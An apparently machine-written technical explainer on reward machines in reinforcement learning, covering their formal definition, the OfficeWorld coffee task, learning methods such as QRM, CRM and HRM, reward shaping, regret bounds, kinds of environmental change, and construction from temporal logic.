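# Reward machines and how they are created, learned and revised when the environment changes

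## What a reward machine is, and what can change around it

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that determines the reward a reinforcement learning agent earns from the high-level events that have happened so far. A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states, is in one of them at a time, and moves between them by fixed rules as inputs arrive. In a reward machine, the inputs are events such as "coffee picked up", the states record how far the task has progressed, and each move yields a reward.

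Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They argued that because someone has to program a reward function anyway, there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent that must learn from it. The abbreviation RM can also refer to a neural "reward model", which is used to train language models and is not a reward machine. A reward machine for a simple task has three or four states, and a person can draw, read and edit it. When it needs editing depends on which of several quite different kinds of change has occurred.

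### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment it does not fully know, observes the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the reward only on these and the next state, not on how the agent reached the current state.

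A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. Discounting therefore favours short routes to a reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fourth action counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the same reward on the tenth action counts for about 0.39.

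The Q-value of a state and an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. For an optimal policy the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over possible next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. An agent that has these values needs no further planning, since it can pick the action with the highest value. Algorithms such as Q-learning estimate the values from experience, without requiring p.

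### Why position alone cannot fix the reward

The standard example is OfficeWorld, a grid 12 cells wide and 9 high. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules. The agent observes its position and moves up, down, left or right. Moves always succeed, except that an agent walking into a wall stays where it is. Some cells hold a coffee machine, mail, an office, decorations, or one of four marks A to D. In the coffee task, the agent must visit the coffee machine and then the office, for a reward of 1. In the usual version, stepping on a decoration breaks it and ends the episode in failure.

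Suppose the agent starts at (4, 6), with a coffee machine next to it at (3, 6) and the office two cells below at (4, 4). If it steps left, steps back and walks down twice, it delivers coffee and earns 1. If it walks straight down, it arrives without coffee and earns 0. Both walks end with the same transition, the move down from (4, 5) to (4, 4). A reward function r(s, a, s′) assigns one number to that transition, so it cannot be correct for both walks. The reward is non-Markovian because it depends on what happened earlier.

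A designer can repair this by hand, adding "carrying coffee" to the state description. *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues) traces systematic versions of this repair back to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, who in 1996 proposed decision processes whose rewards depend on the whole history. Their successors often wrote the rewarded histories as temporal logic formulas, which they compiled into automata. Work on reward machines focuses on the automaton itself, however it was produced.

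### The formal definition

A reward machine needs a vocabulary. A proposition is a high-level event that is true or false at a time step, and P is the set of all propositions in use. OfficeWorld has eight of them, for coffee, mail, office, decoration and the four marks. A label is the set of propositions that are true at one step, and it may be empty. In the definition of Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, the machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩ with these parts:

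- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the initial one.
- F is a set of terminal states, separate from U, at which the task ends. It is empty for a task that never ends.
- δᵤ is the state-transition function. It takes a machine state and a label and returns the next machine state.
- δᵣ is the reward function of the machine, and it comes in two forms.

In the original form, δᵣ returns a reward function for each machine state. While the machine is in state u, the agent receives r(s, a, s′), where r = δᵣ(u), so the reward can depend on the exact position and action. A designer could use this to penalize energy use only while the robot carries a load. In a simple reward machine, δᵣ takes a machine state and a label and returns a number. Any simple machine can be written in the original form, because a reward function can look up the label and return the same number. Nearly all the examples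 in the literature are simple machines.

Papers differ in where they attach a reward machine's output. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues attached reward functions to the transitions between machine states. In the later paper they attached them to the states instead, which requires fewer functions. In automata theory, a machine with outputs on its transitions is a Mealy machine, and one with outputs on its states is a Moore machine. Simple reward machines are Mealy machines.

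The labelling function L connects the machine to the environment by mapping each transition (s, a, s′) to a label. In OfficeWorld it is a lookup from cells to events. On a robot it would be a set of sensors or a trained classifier, which can make mistakes. The machine receives only the label, not the position, so two environments with entirely different maps can share one machine if each has its own detector for coffee and office.

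### The coffee task, step by step

The machine for the coffee task has two working states: u₀, where the agent has no coffee, and u₁, where it carries coffee. Parac and colleagues add an accepting state, which marks success, and a rejecting state, which marks unrecoverable failure. A label with coffee but without office or decoration moves the machine from u₀ to u₁. The office moves it from u₁ to the accepting state, with a reward of 1. A decoration moves it from either working state to the rejecting state. An empty label leaves the state unchanged and gives a reward of 0.

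Here is the successful walk described above, as Parac and colleagues record it:

| Action | Position | Label | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4, 6) | empty | u₀ | none yet |
| left | (3, 6) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | empty | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | empty | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | office | accepting | 1 |

The agent visits (4, 6) twice, once with the machine in u₀ and once with it in u₁, and the best action differs between the visits. If the agent walks straight down to the office, the labels are empty, empty, office. The machine is still in u₀ when it receives the office label, so it outputs 0.

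*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a variant of the successful walk in which the agent bumps into the wall beside the coffee machine and so receives the coffee label twice in a row. The second label changes nothing, because the reward machine is already in u₁. The reward machine saves memory by tracking only its current state instead of the full label sequence. With nine possible labels (eight single events and the empty one), five steps allow 59,049 label sequences in principle, and the reward machine sorts them all into four groups, one for each of its states.

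### The product of environment and machine

An agent that sees only its position still faces a non-Markovian reward. Letting the policy depend on both the environment state s and the machine state u fixes this. The pairs ⟨s, u⟩ are the states of a new decision process, called the product. When the agent takes action a in ⟨s, u⟩, the environment moves to s′ with its ordinary probability p(s′ | s, a). The labelling function L assigns this transition a label, and the machine moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)). For a simple machine, the reward is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

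That last expression depends only on the current pair, the action and the resulting state, so the reward is Markovian in the product. Toro Icarte and colleagues state that a policy earns the same expected discounted return in the product as in the original task with its machine. Any method that works for ordinary Markov decision processes therefore works here too, with the same guarantees.

The drawback is a larger state space. OfficeWorld has 108 cells and the coffee task has two working machine states, so the learner faces 216 pairs of cell and machine state. Each further machine state adds another 108. De Giacomo and colleagues call the added states the overhead and try to keep it small, since a learner has to explore all of them.

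The equivalence also depends on the components that define the product. The product's transition rule combines the environment's probabilities p, the labelling function L and the machine's own δᵤ, while its reward combines L with δᵣ. Changing any of these changes the product and therefore the Q-values. But a Q-value is a single number for each action in each pair of environment and machine states, so a drop in it doesn't show which component changed.

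### What a finite machine cannot express

A reward machine can distinguish only the kinds of histories that regular expressions can. It can represent sequences, loops, alternatives and prohibitions such as "never step on a decoration", but not unbounded counting.

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the limit with a small grid of letters. The agent must observe A some number of times N, then B once, then C exactly N times, where N varies from episode to episode without an upper bound. Suppose a machine with n states could reward this correctly. There are n + 1 sequences containing between one and n + 1 A's and nothing else, which is more than the number of states, so two of them, with i and j A's, must leave the machine in the same state. From there, a B followed by i C's produces the same outputs in both cases, though only the first should be rewarded.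 The machine therefore either rewards the wrong sequence as well or fails to reward the right one.

The argument depends on N being unbounded. If N never exceeded ten, about twenty machine states would be enough, roughly half to count the A's and half to count down the C's. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) makes the same point about a counting task, where one can build a reward machine for any particular N but not a single machine that works for every N.

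Several variants extend the reward machine further. Bester and colleagues add counters, *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, and *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) adds numeric inputs such as the distance to a target. Counters and stacks enlarge the product because the policy may need their contents as input. The number of possible stack contents can grow exponentially with episode length, so Varricchione and colleagues also study policies that use only the top few symbols on the stack.

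A standard machine also outputs one fixed reward for a given sequence of labels, so it cannot fit two episodes with identical labels but different rewards. This restriction will matter more for revision. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) relaxes it for noisy rewards.

### Traces and their three classes

A trace is the sequence of labels from one episode, together with the rewards or the outcome that went with it. It is the raw material from which an agent infers a machine or checks one. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, pair each label with the reward received at that step. Parac and colleagues instead classify whole traces by how the episode stood at its last step:

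- A goal trace ends with the task achieved. The walk in the table above is one.
- A dead-end trace ends in a terminal failure, for instance on a broken decoration.
- An incomplete trace has reached neither. The agent may have run out of steps, or the episode may still be under way.

A machine is valid for a goal trace if it finishes in the accepting state, for a dead-end trace if it finishes in the rejecting state, and for an incomplete trace if it finishes in neither. A single incomplete trace is weak evidence, but it can rule out machines. For example, the direct walk to the office, with labels empty, empty, office, is incomplete, so it rules out a machine that accepts as soon as the agent reaches the office.

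These classes depend on how the designer ends an episode. In the 2018 version of the coffee task, breaking a decoration sends the machine to a state from which no further reward is possible, but the machine has no terminal states and the agent can keep walking. The rewards are the same as in the later version. If the environment does not end the episode there either, an inference method that relies on outcomes has to treat these episodes as incomplete rather than as dead ends.

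### Four situations that all get called change

The target machine describes the true reward rule at a given time. The candidate machine is the agent's current estimate of that rule, which it uses for training. A counterexample is an observed trace whose rewards or outcome the candidate predicts incorrectly. Relearning means replacing the candidate with a machine inferred from an updated set of traces.

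| Situation | Target machine | What the agent knows | Traces gathered earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised estimate | Fixed | It has to infer the machine | Remain correct |
| Announced new task | New | It learns that the task is new, and often receives a specification | Describe the old task |
| Unannounced reward change | New from some moment on | Nothing about the switch | May contradict later traces |
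| Changed surroundings | Fixed | Often nothing | Reflect old routes, objects or detectors |

An agent may revise its estimate of the reward machine many times while the task stays the same. The method of Xu and colleagues is typical. The agent starts with a candidate machine, trains on it, and stores every counterexample it meets. It then infers the smallest machine that reproduces all the rewards in the stored set, and continues training. Xu and colleagues prove that this process converges almost surely to an optimal policy if episodes are long enough and the inference step returns a smallest machine. The proof assumes a single fixed reward function. The algorithm never discards a counterexample, which is sensible in a fixed task because old traces remain as valid as new ones.

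When a new task is announced, the agent knows that the goal has changed, and the difficulty is reusing what it learned before. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives an agent a series of tasks written in a temporal logic, extends its reward machine automatically as tasks arrive, and transfers knowledge from one task to the next. This agent outperforms one that learns each target task from scratch. Such results measure transfer, but they don't test whether an agent would notice an unannounced new task.

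Rewards can also change without the agent being told. Suppose delivering coffee to the office is no longer rewarded, but delivering mail is. The label sequence coffee, then office, used to give a reward of 1 and now gives 0. No deterministic reward machine can fit both the old and new traces, however many states it has, so an agent that pools them and searches for one will fail. To recover, the agent has to set aside some evidence that was accurate when recorded, which the algorithm for a fixed task had no reason to do.

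The surroundings can also change while the task is still coffee and then office. A new wall alters the dynamics, so the agent needs a new route, but the reward machine is still correct. If someone moves the coffee machine, the labelling function has to return "coffee" for a different cell, and the rule of the task again stays the same. A failing detector is harder to deal with. If it misses the coffee, the reward machine stays in u₀ while the agent is carrying a cup, and the reward at the office seems inexplicable. Parac and colleagues point out that detectors outside simulations are rarely perfect. A constant error rate is part of a fixed problem, though, so only a shift in the errors counts as change here.

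The line between the surroundings and the reward rule is less clear than the table suggests. Xu and colleagues note that several machines can encode the same reward function, differing only on label sequences that the environment never produces. The published coffee machines are an example. Once the agent carries coffee, the 2018 machine gives the reward for reaching the office regardless of what else is true at that step, whereas the 2020 machine gives it only if no decoration breaks at the same time. No cell of the usual grid holds both an office and a decoration, so the two machines give the same rewards on every possible trace. If a decoration were placed in the office, their rewards could differ. An agent that had inferred the 2018 machine could then find it contradicted by the rewards it received, even though the designer had intended the 2020 rule all along and the rule had not changed.

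Surveys of changing environments make similar distinctions. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review, sorts problems by which component varies and what drives the variation. It found that changing rewards and transitions were commonly studied and changing observation functions much less so, and it reported no known approach that let every component change. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey agents that adapt by using their recorded history while their parameters stay fixed. They distinguish between what changes, how the change unfolds and how much of it the agent can observe, and they warn against treating success on one combination as evidence about another. For reward machines, that warning applies most directly to the word "adaptive", which can describe either an agent that is still learning a fixed rule or one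 that follows a rule as it changes.

One trace can fit several of the four descriptions. Suppose the agent records coffee, then office, and receives 0 where its candidate machine predicts 1. The candidate may have lacked a condition from the start, the environment may have stopped rewarding this sequence yesterday, or the coffee detector may have fired by mistake. The agent should relearn the machine from all the traces in the first case, relearn it from the recent traces in the second, and leave it unchanged in the third.

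## How an agent learns a policy from a given machine

An agent that has a reward machine still has to learn a policy. The standard methods assume that the machine is correct and fixed, and that the labelling function is always accurate. They differ in how much the agent learns from each step and in what it must store.

### Q-learning on the product

The simplest method runs ordinary Q-learning on the product of environment and machine. The agent keeps a number q(s, u, a) for every environment state s, machine state u and action a. Usually it takes the action with the highest number, and with a small probability ε it acts at random. After each step it observes s′, and the machine supplies the reward r and the next machine state u′. The agent then moves the stored number towards a target:

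q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α · [ r + γ · max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a) ]

The maximum runs over the next actions a′, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. If the step ends the episode, the target is r alone.

Q-learning is off-policy, so it can estimate the values of an optimal policy from steps taken under a different policy. With a table of values, it converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every product state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

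This method's weakness is that each step changes only one entry. An agent that reaches the office without coffee learns only that reaching it without coffee gives no reward. It has to reach the office again with coffee before it learns anything about delivering, even though the machine already determines what reward the same step would have given with coffee.

### One Q-function per machine state

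Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses that information. The agent keeps a separate Q-function q_u for each machine state u and updates all of them after every step:

q_u(s, a) ← q_u(s, a) + α · [ r_u + γ · max q_u′(s′, a′) − q_u(s, a) ], for every u in U

Here r_u is the reward the machine would give for this step from state u, and u′ is the state it would move to. The agent chooses actions using the Q-function for the machine's actual current state. When a label moves the machine from u to u′, the target for q_u includes a value from q_u′, so the value of finishing the task spreads back from later machine states to earlier ones.

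The same loop can cover several tasks. Toro Icarte and colleagues give an example with three machines of four, four and five states, which makes 13 Q-functions, one for each state. A step the agent takes while patrolling also trains it to deliver coffee. If there are too many Q-functions to update at every step, the agent can update a random subset.

### Replaying a step from every machine state

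Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), a method by Toro Icarte and colleagues, generates additional training data from each real step. For every machine state u, it creates one experience ⟨s, u, a, r, s′, u′⟩, as if the agent had been in that state. An off-policy learner then trains on all of these experiences.

Take the agent that walks straight to the office without coffee. Its second move goes down from (4, 5) to (4, 4), and the label is "office". Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let all stored values start at 0. CRM turns this one move into two experiences:

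| Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward | Target | Stored value for "down" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee (real) | u₀ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 · 0 = 0 | stays at 0 |
| u₁, with coffee (counterfactual) | accepting | 1 | 1 | rises from 0 to 0.5 |

Written out, the updates are:

q((4, 5), u₀, down) ← 0 + 0.5 · [ 0 + 0.9 · 0 − 0 ] = 0

q((4, 5), u₁, down) ← 0 + 0.5 · [ 1 − 0 ] = 0.5

Q-learning on the product performs only the first update, which changes nothing. The second update gives the agent useful information about delivering coffee before it has ever picked any up. If the agent repeats the walk in the next episode, its first move, from (4, 6) to (4, 5), raises q((4, 6), u₁, down) to 0.5 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.225. After a few such walks, the agent can reach the office from anywhere along the route by following the values for u₁.

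CRM and QRM perform identical updates when a table stores the Q-values, but they differ when neural networks estimate them. QRM then needs a separate network for each machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an extra input. This makes CRM easy to combine with existing algorithms such as deep Q-networks (DQN) and, for continuous actions, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG).

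The replay is valid because the environment's response depends only on the state s and action a. An agent with coffee would have moved from (4, 5) to (4, 4) with the same probability. If carrying a full cup made a robot slip more often, s would have to include the cup, and the agent could no longer replay a step taken without coffee as if it had coffee. The replay also spreads labelling errors to other machine states. If the detector misses the office when the agent visits without coffee, the agent wrongly learns from CRM that visiting with coffee earns nothing. When labels are unreliable, the agent can keep a probability distribution over machine states instead of assuming it is in a particular one.

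Later work has extended the technique to other automata. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) applies it to machines that take the environment state as input instead of a label, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) to automata that come from temporal logic. In *About Time* (2025), the machines contain clocks, and the agent replays each step with different clock values and delays. This gave significantly higher returns and shorter episodes on two small benchmark tasks.

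### One option per edge

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) splits the task into smaller ones. An option is a policy for a subtask, with rules for where it can start and when it stops. HRM creates one option for each pair of machine states ⟨u, w⟩ with an edge from u to w. The option starts in u, and its goal is to move the machine to w. It stops when the machine leaves u or the episode ends. In the coffee task, one option fetches coffee and another takes it to the office.

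The agent learns at two levels. Within an option, it updates q_{u,w}(s, a) by Q-learning with a modified reward: the machine's own reward, plus a bonus r⁺ if the step moves the machine to w, or a penalty r⁻ if it moves the machine to some other state. Each real step updates every option, by the same counterfactual replay as in CRM. Above the options, a high-level policy chooses which one to run. When an option ends after k steps, the agent updates

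q(s, u, w) ← q(s, u, w) + α · [ R + γᵏ · max q(s′, u′, w′) − q(s, u, w) ]

where R is the discounted reward collected while the option ran, and the maximum runs over the options available in u′.

This helps when the task allows a choice. To deliver both coffee and mail, the agent can fetch either one first, and the high-level policy can learn to start with the nearer one. The reward machine for this task has nine options, four of which stay in the same machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues left out such options in their experiments, along with those that lead to broken decorations.

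*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* describes a variant that stores each option's policy under the condition on its edge, such as "coffee". If two machine states have outgoing edges with the same condition, the options for those edges share one policy.

### Which methods reach an optimal policy

With a table of values, QRM, CRM and Q-learning on the product all converge to an optimal policy. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove this for QRM by showing that each of its updates is a Q-learning update on the product, with the correct reward and next state. CRM's experiences follow the product's transition probabilities, so the classical convergence proof for Q-learning applies to them too. None of these guarantees hold with neural networks.

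HRM can settle on a worse policy even when its values are stored in a table, because each option learns to finish its own subtask as fast as possible, regardless of what comes next. Suppose one coffee machine is 2 steps from the agent and 10 from the office, and another is 4 steps from each. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1, the coffee option gets a discounted reward of 0.9 at the first machine and about 0.73 at the second, so it learns to go to the first. The whole delivery then takes 12 steps instead of 8, and its discounted reward is about 0.31 instead of 0.48. The high-level policy can't correct this, because only one option fetches coffee. QRM and CRM avoid the problem because their value for picking up coffee includes the value of what follows.

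A hierarchical method can still have a weaker guarantee. Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, study tasks that never end, in which the agent maximises its average reward per step. They prove that the expected squared error of the option values shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k after k iterations, and they extend the result to hierarchical reward machines. The values converge to those of the best choice among the available options, so the agent is still limited by the options it is given.

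### Extra reward for progress

The coffee task pays only on delivery, so an untrained agent can go for many episodes without any reward. Potential-based shaping adds payments along the way. It attaches a number Φ(u), the shaping potential, to each machine state, and a step from u to u′ earns the extra reward

r_s = γΦ(u′) − Φ(u)

The potentials can be based on distance to the accepting state u_A. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* sets Φ(u) = |U| − d(u, u_A), where |U| is the number of machine states and d is the distance in edges. The coffee machine has four states, including the accepting and rejecting ones. If d is the length of the longest route without repeated states, then Φ(u₀) = 2, Φ(u₁) = 3 and Φ(u_A) = 4. With γ = 0.99, picking up coffee adds 0.97 to the reward and delivering it adds 0.96, while a step without progress reduces the reward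 by 0.02 in u₀ or 0.03 in u₁.

The shaping reward depends on how the distance d is defined. The machine also has a direct edge from u₀ to the accepting state, for the case where coffee and office occur at the same step, though no cell of the usual grid can trigger it. If d is the length of the shortest route, this edge puts u₀ one step from acceptance and raises Φ(u₀) to 3. Picking up coffee then earns −0.03, the same as standing still, so the shaping no longer encourages the agent to fetch coffee.

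Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged because the extra rewards cancel along an episode. Write u(t) for the machine state after t steps. The discounted sum of the extra rewards begins

[ γΦ(u(1)) − Φ(u(0)) ] + γ · [ γΦ(u(2)) − Φ(u(1)) ] + …

The term γΦ(u(1)) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. After T steps, only this remains:

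γᵀΦ(u(T)) − Φ(u(0))

If all terminal states have potential 0, the first term is 0 when the episode ends. In a task that never ends, it shrinks to 0 as T grows. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(u₀), so the best policy stays the same. The same argument applies from any later point, so shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in ⟨s, u⟩ by Φ(u).

The distance formula does not meet the condition on terminal states. The accepting state has potential 4, and the rejecting state, from which acceptance is impossible, has a potential of about minus one million in practice. In OfficeWorld the fastest delivery is still the best policy, because moves always succeed. But if the agent could slip onto a decoration, the huge penalty could make it take a long detour that isn't worthwhile in the original task.

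Toro Icarte and colleagues set all terminal potentials to 0. For the other states they compute v(u), the best return possible if the agent could choose the labels directly, and set Φ(u) = −v(u). With γ = 0.9, this gives Φ(u₀) = −0.9 and Φ(u₁) = −1. A step without progress now earns 0.09 before the coffee and 0.1 after it, and delivery earns an extra 1. Oddly, breaking a decoration also earns an extra 0.9 or 1. The cancellation makes this harmless, as the discounted totals show:

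- Delivering coffee in four steps earns 0 + 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.81 · 0.1 + 0.729 · 1 = 0.9.
- Breaking a decoration on the first step earns 0.9.
- Wandering forever without coffee earns 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9.

The three differ only in the task's own reward. The proof does not cover how fast the agent learns, though, and shaping has not always helped in experiments.

### The experiments of 2018 and 2022

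In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared QRM with Q-learning on the product and with hierarchical methods that had one option per event. They used three simulated domains:

- In OfficeWorld, agents learned four tasks over 30 runs. QRM quickly reached optimal policies and the hierarchical methods settled on worse ones. Q-learning had not found an optimal policy by the end, after 50,000 steps.
- In a grid modelled on the game Minecraft, agents learned ten crafting tasks on ten random maps. QRM again did best.
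- In a "water world" of moving coloured balls, agents had to touch the balls in a given order. Positions and speeds are continuous there, so the agents used neural networks. QRM beat the alternatives even without a convergence guarantee.

The 2022 journal paper added CRM, HRM and tests on single tasks. CRM and HRM outperformed Q-learning on the product, or its neural counterpart, in every experiment. On the grids, HRM learned faster at first, but CRM then overtook it. Toro Icarte and colleagues also replaced their old performance measure, which exaggerated small differences, with average reward per step. If the best policy takes 100 steps and another takes 104, the second scores 0.66 on the old measure with γ = 0.9, but 0.96 on the new one.

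The methods differed most clearly on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. The first task was to run back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps. CRM completed about nine laps on average and HRM about six. CRM learned to brake before each turning point, whereas HRM reached it at full speed and overshot. DDPG without either method was no better than random after 30 million steps.

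Toro Icarte and colleagues designed the second task to favour HRM. The robot had to run past a series of markers and earned its main reward only at the last one. Replaying steps from other machine states rarely produced that reward, so CRM was unreliable, though some of its runs finished in 120 steps. HRM gave the robot a bonus at every marker and finished in under 90 steps. Counterfactual replay helps most when an agent working on one stage of a task happens to do something useful for another.

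Reward shaping improved Q-learning and CRM in the grid domains but made HRM worse, and the researchers could not fully explain why. It did not help in the continuous domains.

The extra updates also take computing time. On a single OfficeWorld task, training took 2.5 seconds with Q-learning, 11.9 with CRM and 16.1 with HRM. For ten water-world tasks at once, the times were 3.1, 23.4 and 37.1 hours. The extra computing can be worthwhile for a robot whose steps are slow or risky. All of these tests ran in simulation, with a correct machine and perfect labels.

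### Bounds on the reward lost while learning

Convergence proofs apply to an agent that can train forever. Regret measures the total reward an agent loses over a finite number of steps, compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. In the bounds below, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps T, so the average loss per step falls towards zero.

For a general-purpose algorithm on the product, regret grows with the number of machine states. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (Lin and Zhang, 2024) shows how to avoid most of this growth. In a probabilistic machine, the same label can lead to different next states with certain probabilities. In the paper's warehouse example, an item is not ready 20 percent of the time when a robot arrives to collect it. The agent knows the machine and its probabilities but not the environment's,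 so it can use each visit to a location to improve its estimates for all machine states at once, much as CRM does.

For O environment states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the main term of their bound is √(HOAT), up to logarithmic factors. The number of machine states, Q, does not appear in this term. A general-purpose algorithm on the product can do no better than √(HQOAT), which is twice as large for a machine with four states.

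The improved bound applies only once T reaches H³O³A². For OfficeWorld, with 108 cells, four actions and episodes of, say, 100 steps, that is about 20 trillion steps. In experiments on warehouse grids of 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 cells, the algorithm had lower regret than a standard algorithm on the product long before the bound applied, and the gap widened as the grids grew.

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks without episodes. The agent observes the current machine state but has to learn the transition probabilities of both the machine and the environment. For probabilistic machines, the paper's regret bound grows roughly with the sum of Q and O, while the bound for a standard algorithm grows with their product. For deterministic machines and long training, the paper's bound is smaller than the standard one by a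 factor of at least √Q, and by Q^{3/2} in favourable cases, where each machine state leads to only a few others, as in a long cycle. With four machine states, that is a factor of two to eight.

Bourel and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm's regret grows at least as fast as √(DOAT), even if the agent knows the machine. Here D is the diameter of the product, which is the expected number of steps between its two most distant states under the fastest policy for getting from one to the other. A larger machine can still slow learning by increasing D.

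### What the agent has stored

By the end of training, an agent may hold several things that refer to particular machine states:

- **Q-values.** These are the entries q(s, u, a) in a table, the separate networks of QRM, or the weights of CRM's single network, which takes the machine state as input.
- **Replayed experiences.** Agents with neural networks keep past experiences in a buffer and train on them repeatedly. Each one contains a machine state before and after the step, and a reward that came from the machine.
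- **Options.** HRM stores a policy for each connected pair of machine states, and high-level values for choosing among them.
- **Shaping potentials.** Each Φ(u) depends on the machine's edges, and in the version of Toro Icarte and colleagues also on its rewards.
- **Estimated machine transitions.** The agents of Bourel and colleagues count how often each label moved the machine from one state to another.
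- **The current machine state.** In the middle of an episode, this is the agent's only record of its progress.

An edit to the machine can make any of these wrong. The raw steps (s, a, s′) do not refer to machine states, so they remain valid, as does any estimate of the environment's probabilities that the agent has built from them.

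## Writing a machine from logic or natural language

The learning methods described so far start from a finished reward machine. A designer can draw the states and edges by hand for the coffee task, but this is slow and error-prone when a task has many stages. The designer can instead describe the task in a formal logic or in plain English and let a program build the machine. Translation from logic is exact but can produce a very large machine. Language models write compact machines from a sentence or two, but someone has to check the output.

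### From a formula to a machine

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of events. It adds operators for time to the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). The coffee task needs two of them: F φ means that φ holds now or at some later step, and G φ means that φ holds at every step from now on. The task is then

G ¬decoration ∧ F (coffee ∧ F office)

The agent must never step on a decoration, and it must get coffee and, at the same step or later, reach the office.

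One way to turn this formula into a machine is progression, a technique that Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, trace to Bacchus and Kabanza. After each label, a program rewrites the formula into what the agent still has to do, using three rules:

- A proposition becomes "true" if the label contains it and "false" otherwise.
- F ψ becomes (ψ rewritten) ∨ F ψ.
- G ψ becomes (ψ rewritten) ∧ G ψ.

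Suppose the label is "coffee". The part coffee ∧ F office becomes true ∧ F office, which is just F office. The second rule then turns F (coffee ∧ F office) into F office ∨ F (coffee ∧ F office). Any trace that satisfies the right-hand side also satisfies F office, so the program can drop it. On the successful walk from the first section, the formula changes as follows:

| Label | Formula that remains | Machine state |
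|---|---|---|
| empty | G ¬decoration ∧ F (coffee ∧ F office) | u₀ |
| coffee | G ¬decoration ∧ F office | u₁ |
| empty | the same | u₁ |
| empty | the same | u₁ |
| office | G ¬decoration | accepting |

A decoration turns any of these formulas into "false", which corresponds to the rejecting state. No other formulas can arise, so progression yields exactly the four states of the coffee machine. A program can try every label on every formula it finds and so build the complete automaton before the agent takes a step.

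The automaton still needs rewards. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, pair each formula with a number, which the agent earns at every step at which its labels so far satisfy the formula. The machine therefore pays on each transition into an accepting state. This causes a problem if the episode continues after the delivery. The labels still satisfy the formula on the next step, and on the one after, so the agent earns 1 per step for standing still. Camacho and colleagues add a clause to prevent this:

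G (coffee → G (office ↔ final))

Here "final" is true only at the last step of the trace. Once the agent has coffee, it may be at the office only at the last step. One step after the delivery, that visit is no longer at the last step, so the clause is false from then on and the rewards stop. Ending the episode on delivery also stops the rewards.

If a task rewards several formulas, their automata run in parallel and the machine adds up their rewards. Each state of the combined machine consists of one state from each automaton, so automata with four, four and five states can require up to 80 states.

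Translating a single formula can take far more computation. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length n. Growth of the form 2^(2ⁿ) gives 256 for n = 3 and more than four billion for n = 5. The coffee formula has nine symbols but needs only four states, so an automaton can be much smaller than the worst case. Camacho and colleagues point to translation tools that work well in practice, but Brindise and colleagues consider the translation computationally intensive and observe that practical examples tend to be simple, such as reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles.

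### Computing the machine state during a run

A program can create machine states as events arrive instead of building them all in advance. It rewrites the specification after each event and uses what remains as the current state. The machines in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* work this way, using a language designed for checking software while it runs. For example, one specification requires event a, then event b with some number n, then c if n is greater than 2 and d otherwise. After a, and then b with the number 3, only "c" remains.

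The agent receives the remaining specification as part of its state. After each event, the monitor returns one of four verdicts: satisfied whatever happens next, satisfied so far, not yet satisfied, or impossible to satisfy. The designer assigns a reward to each verdict and can add a reward for every change in the remaining specification.

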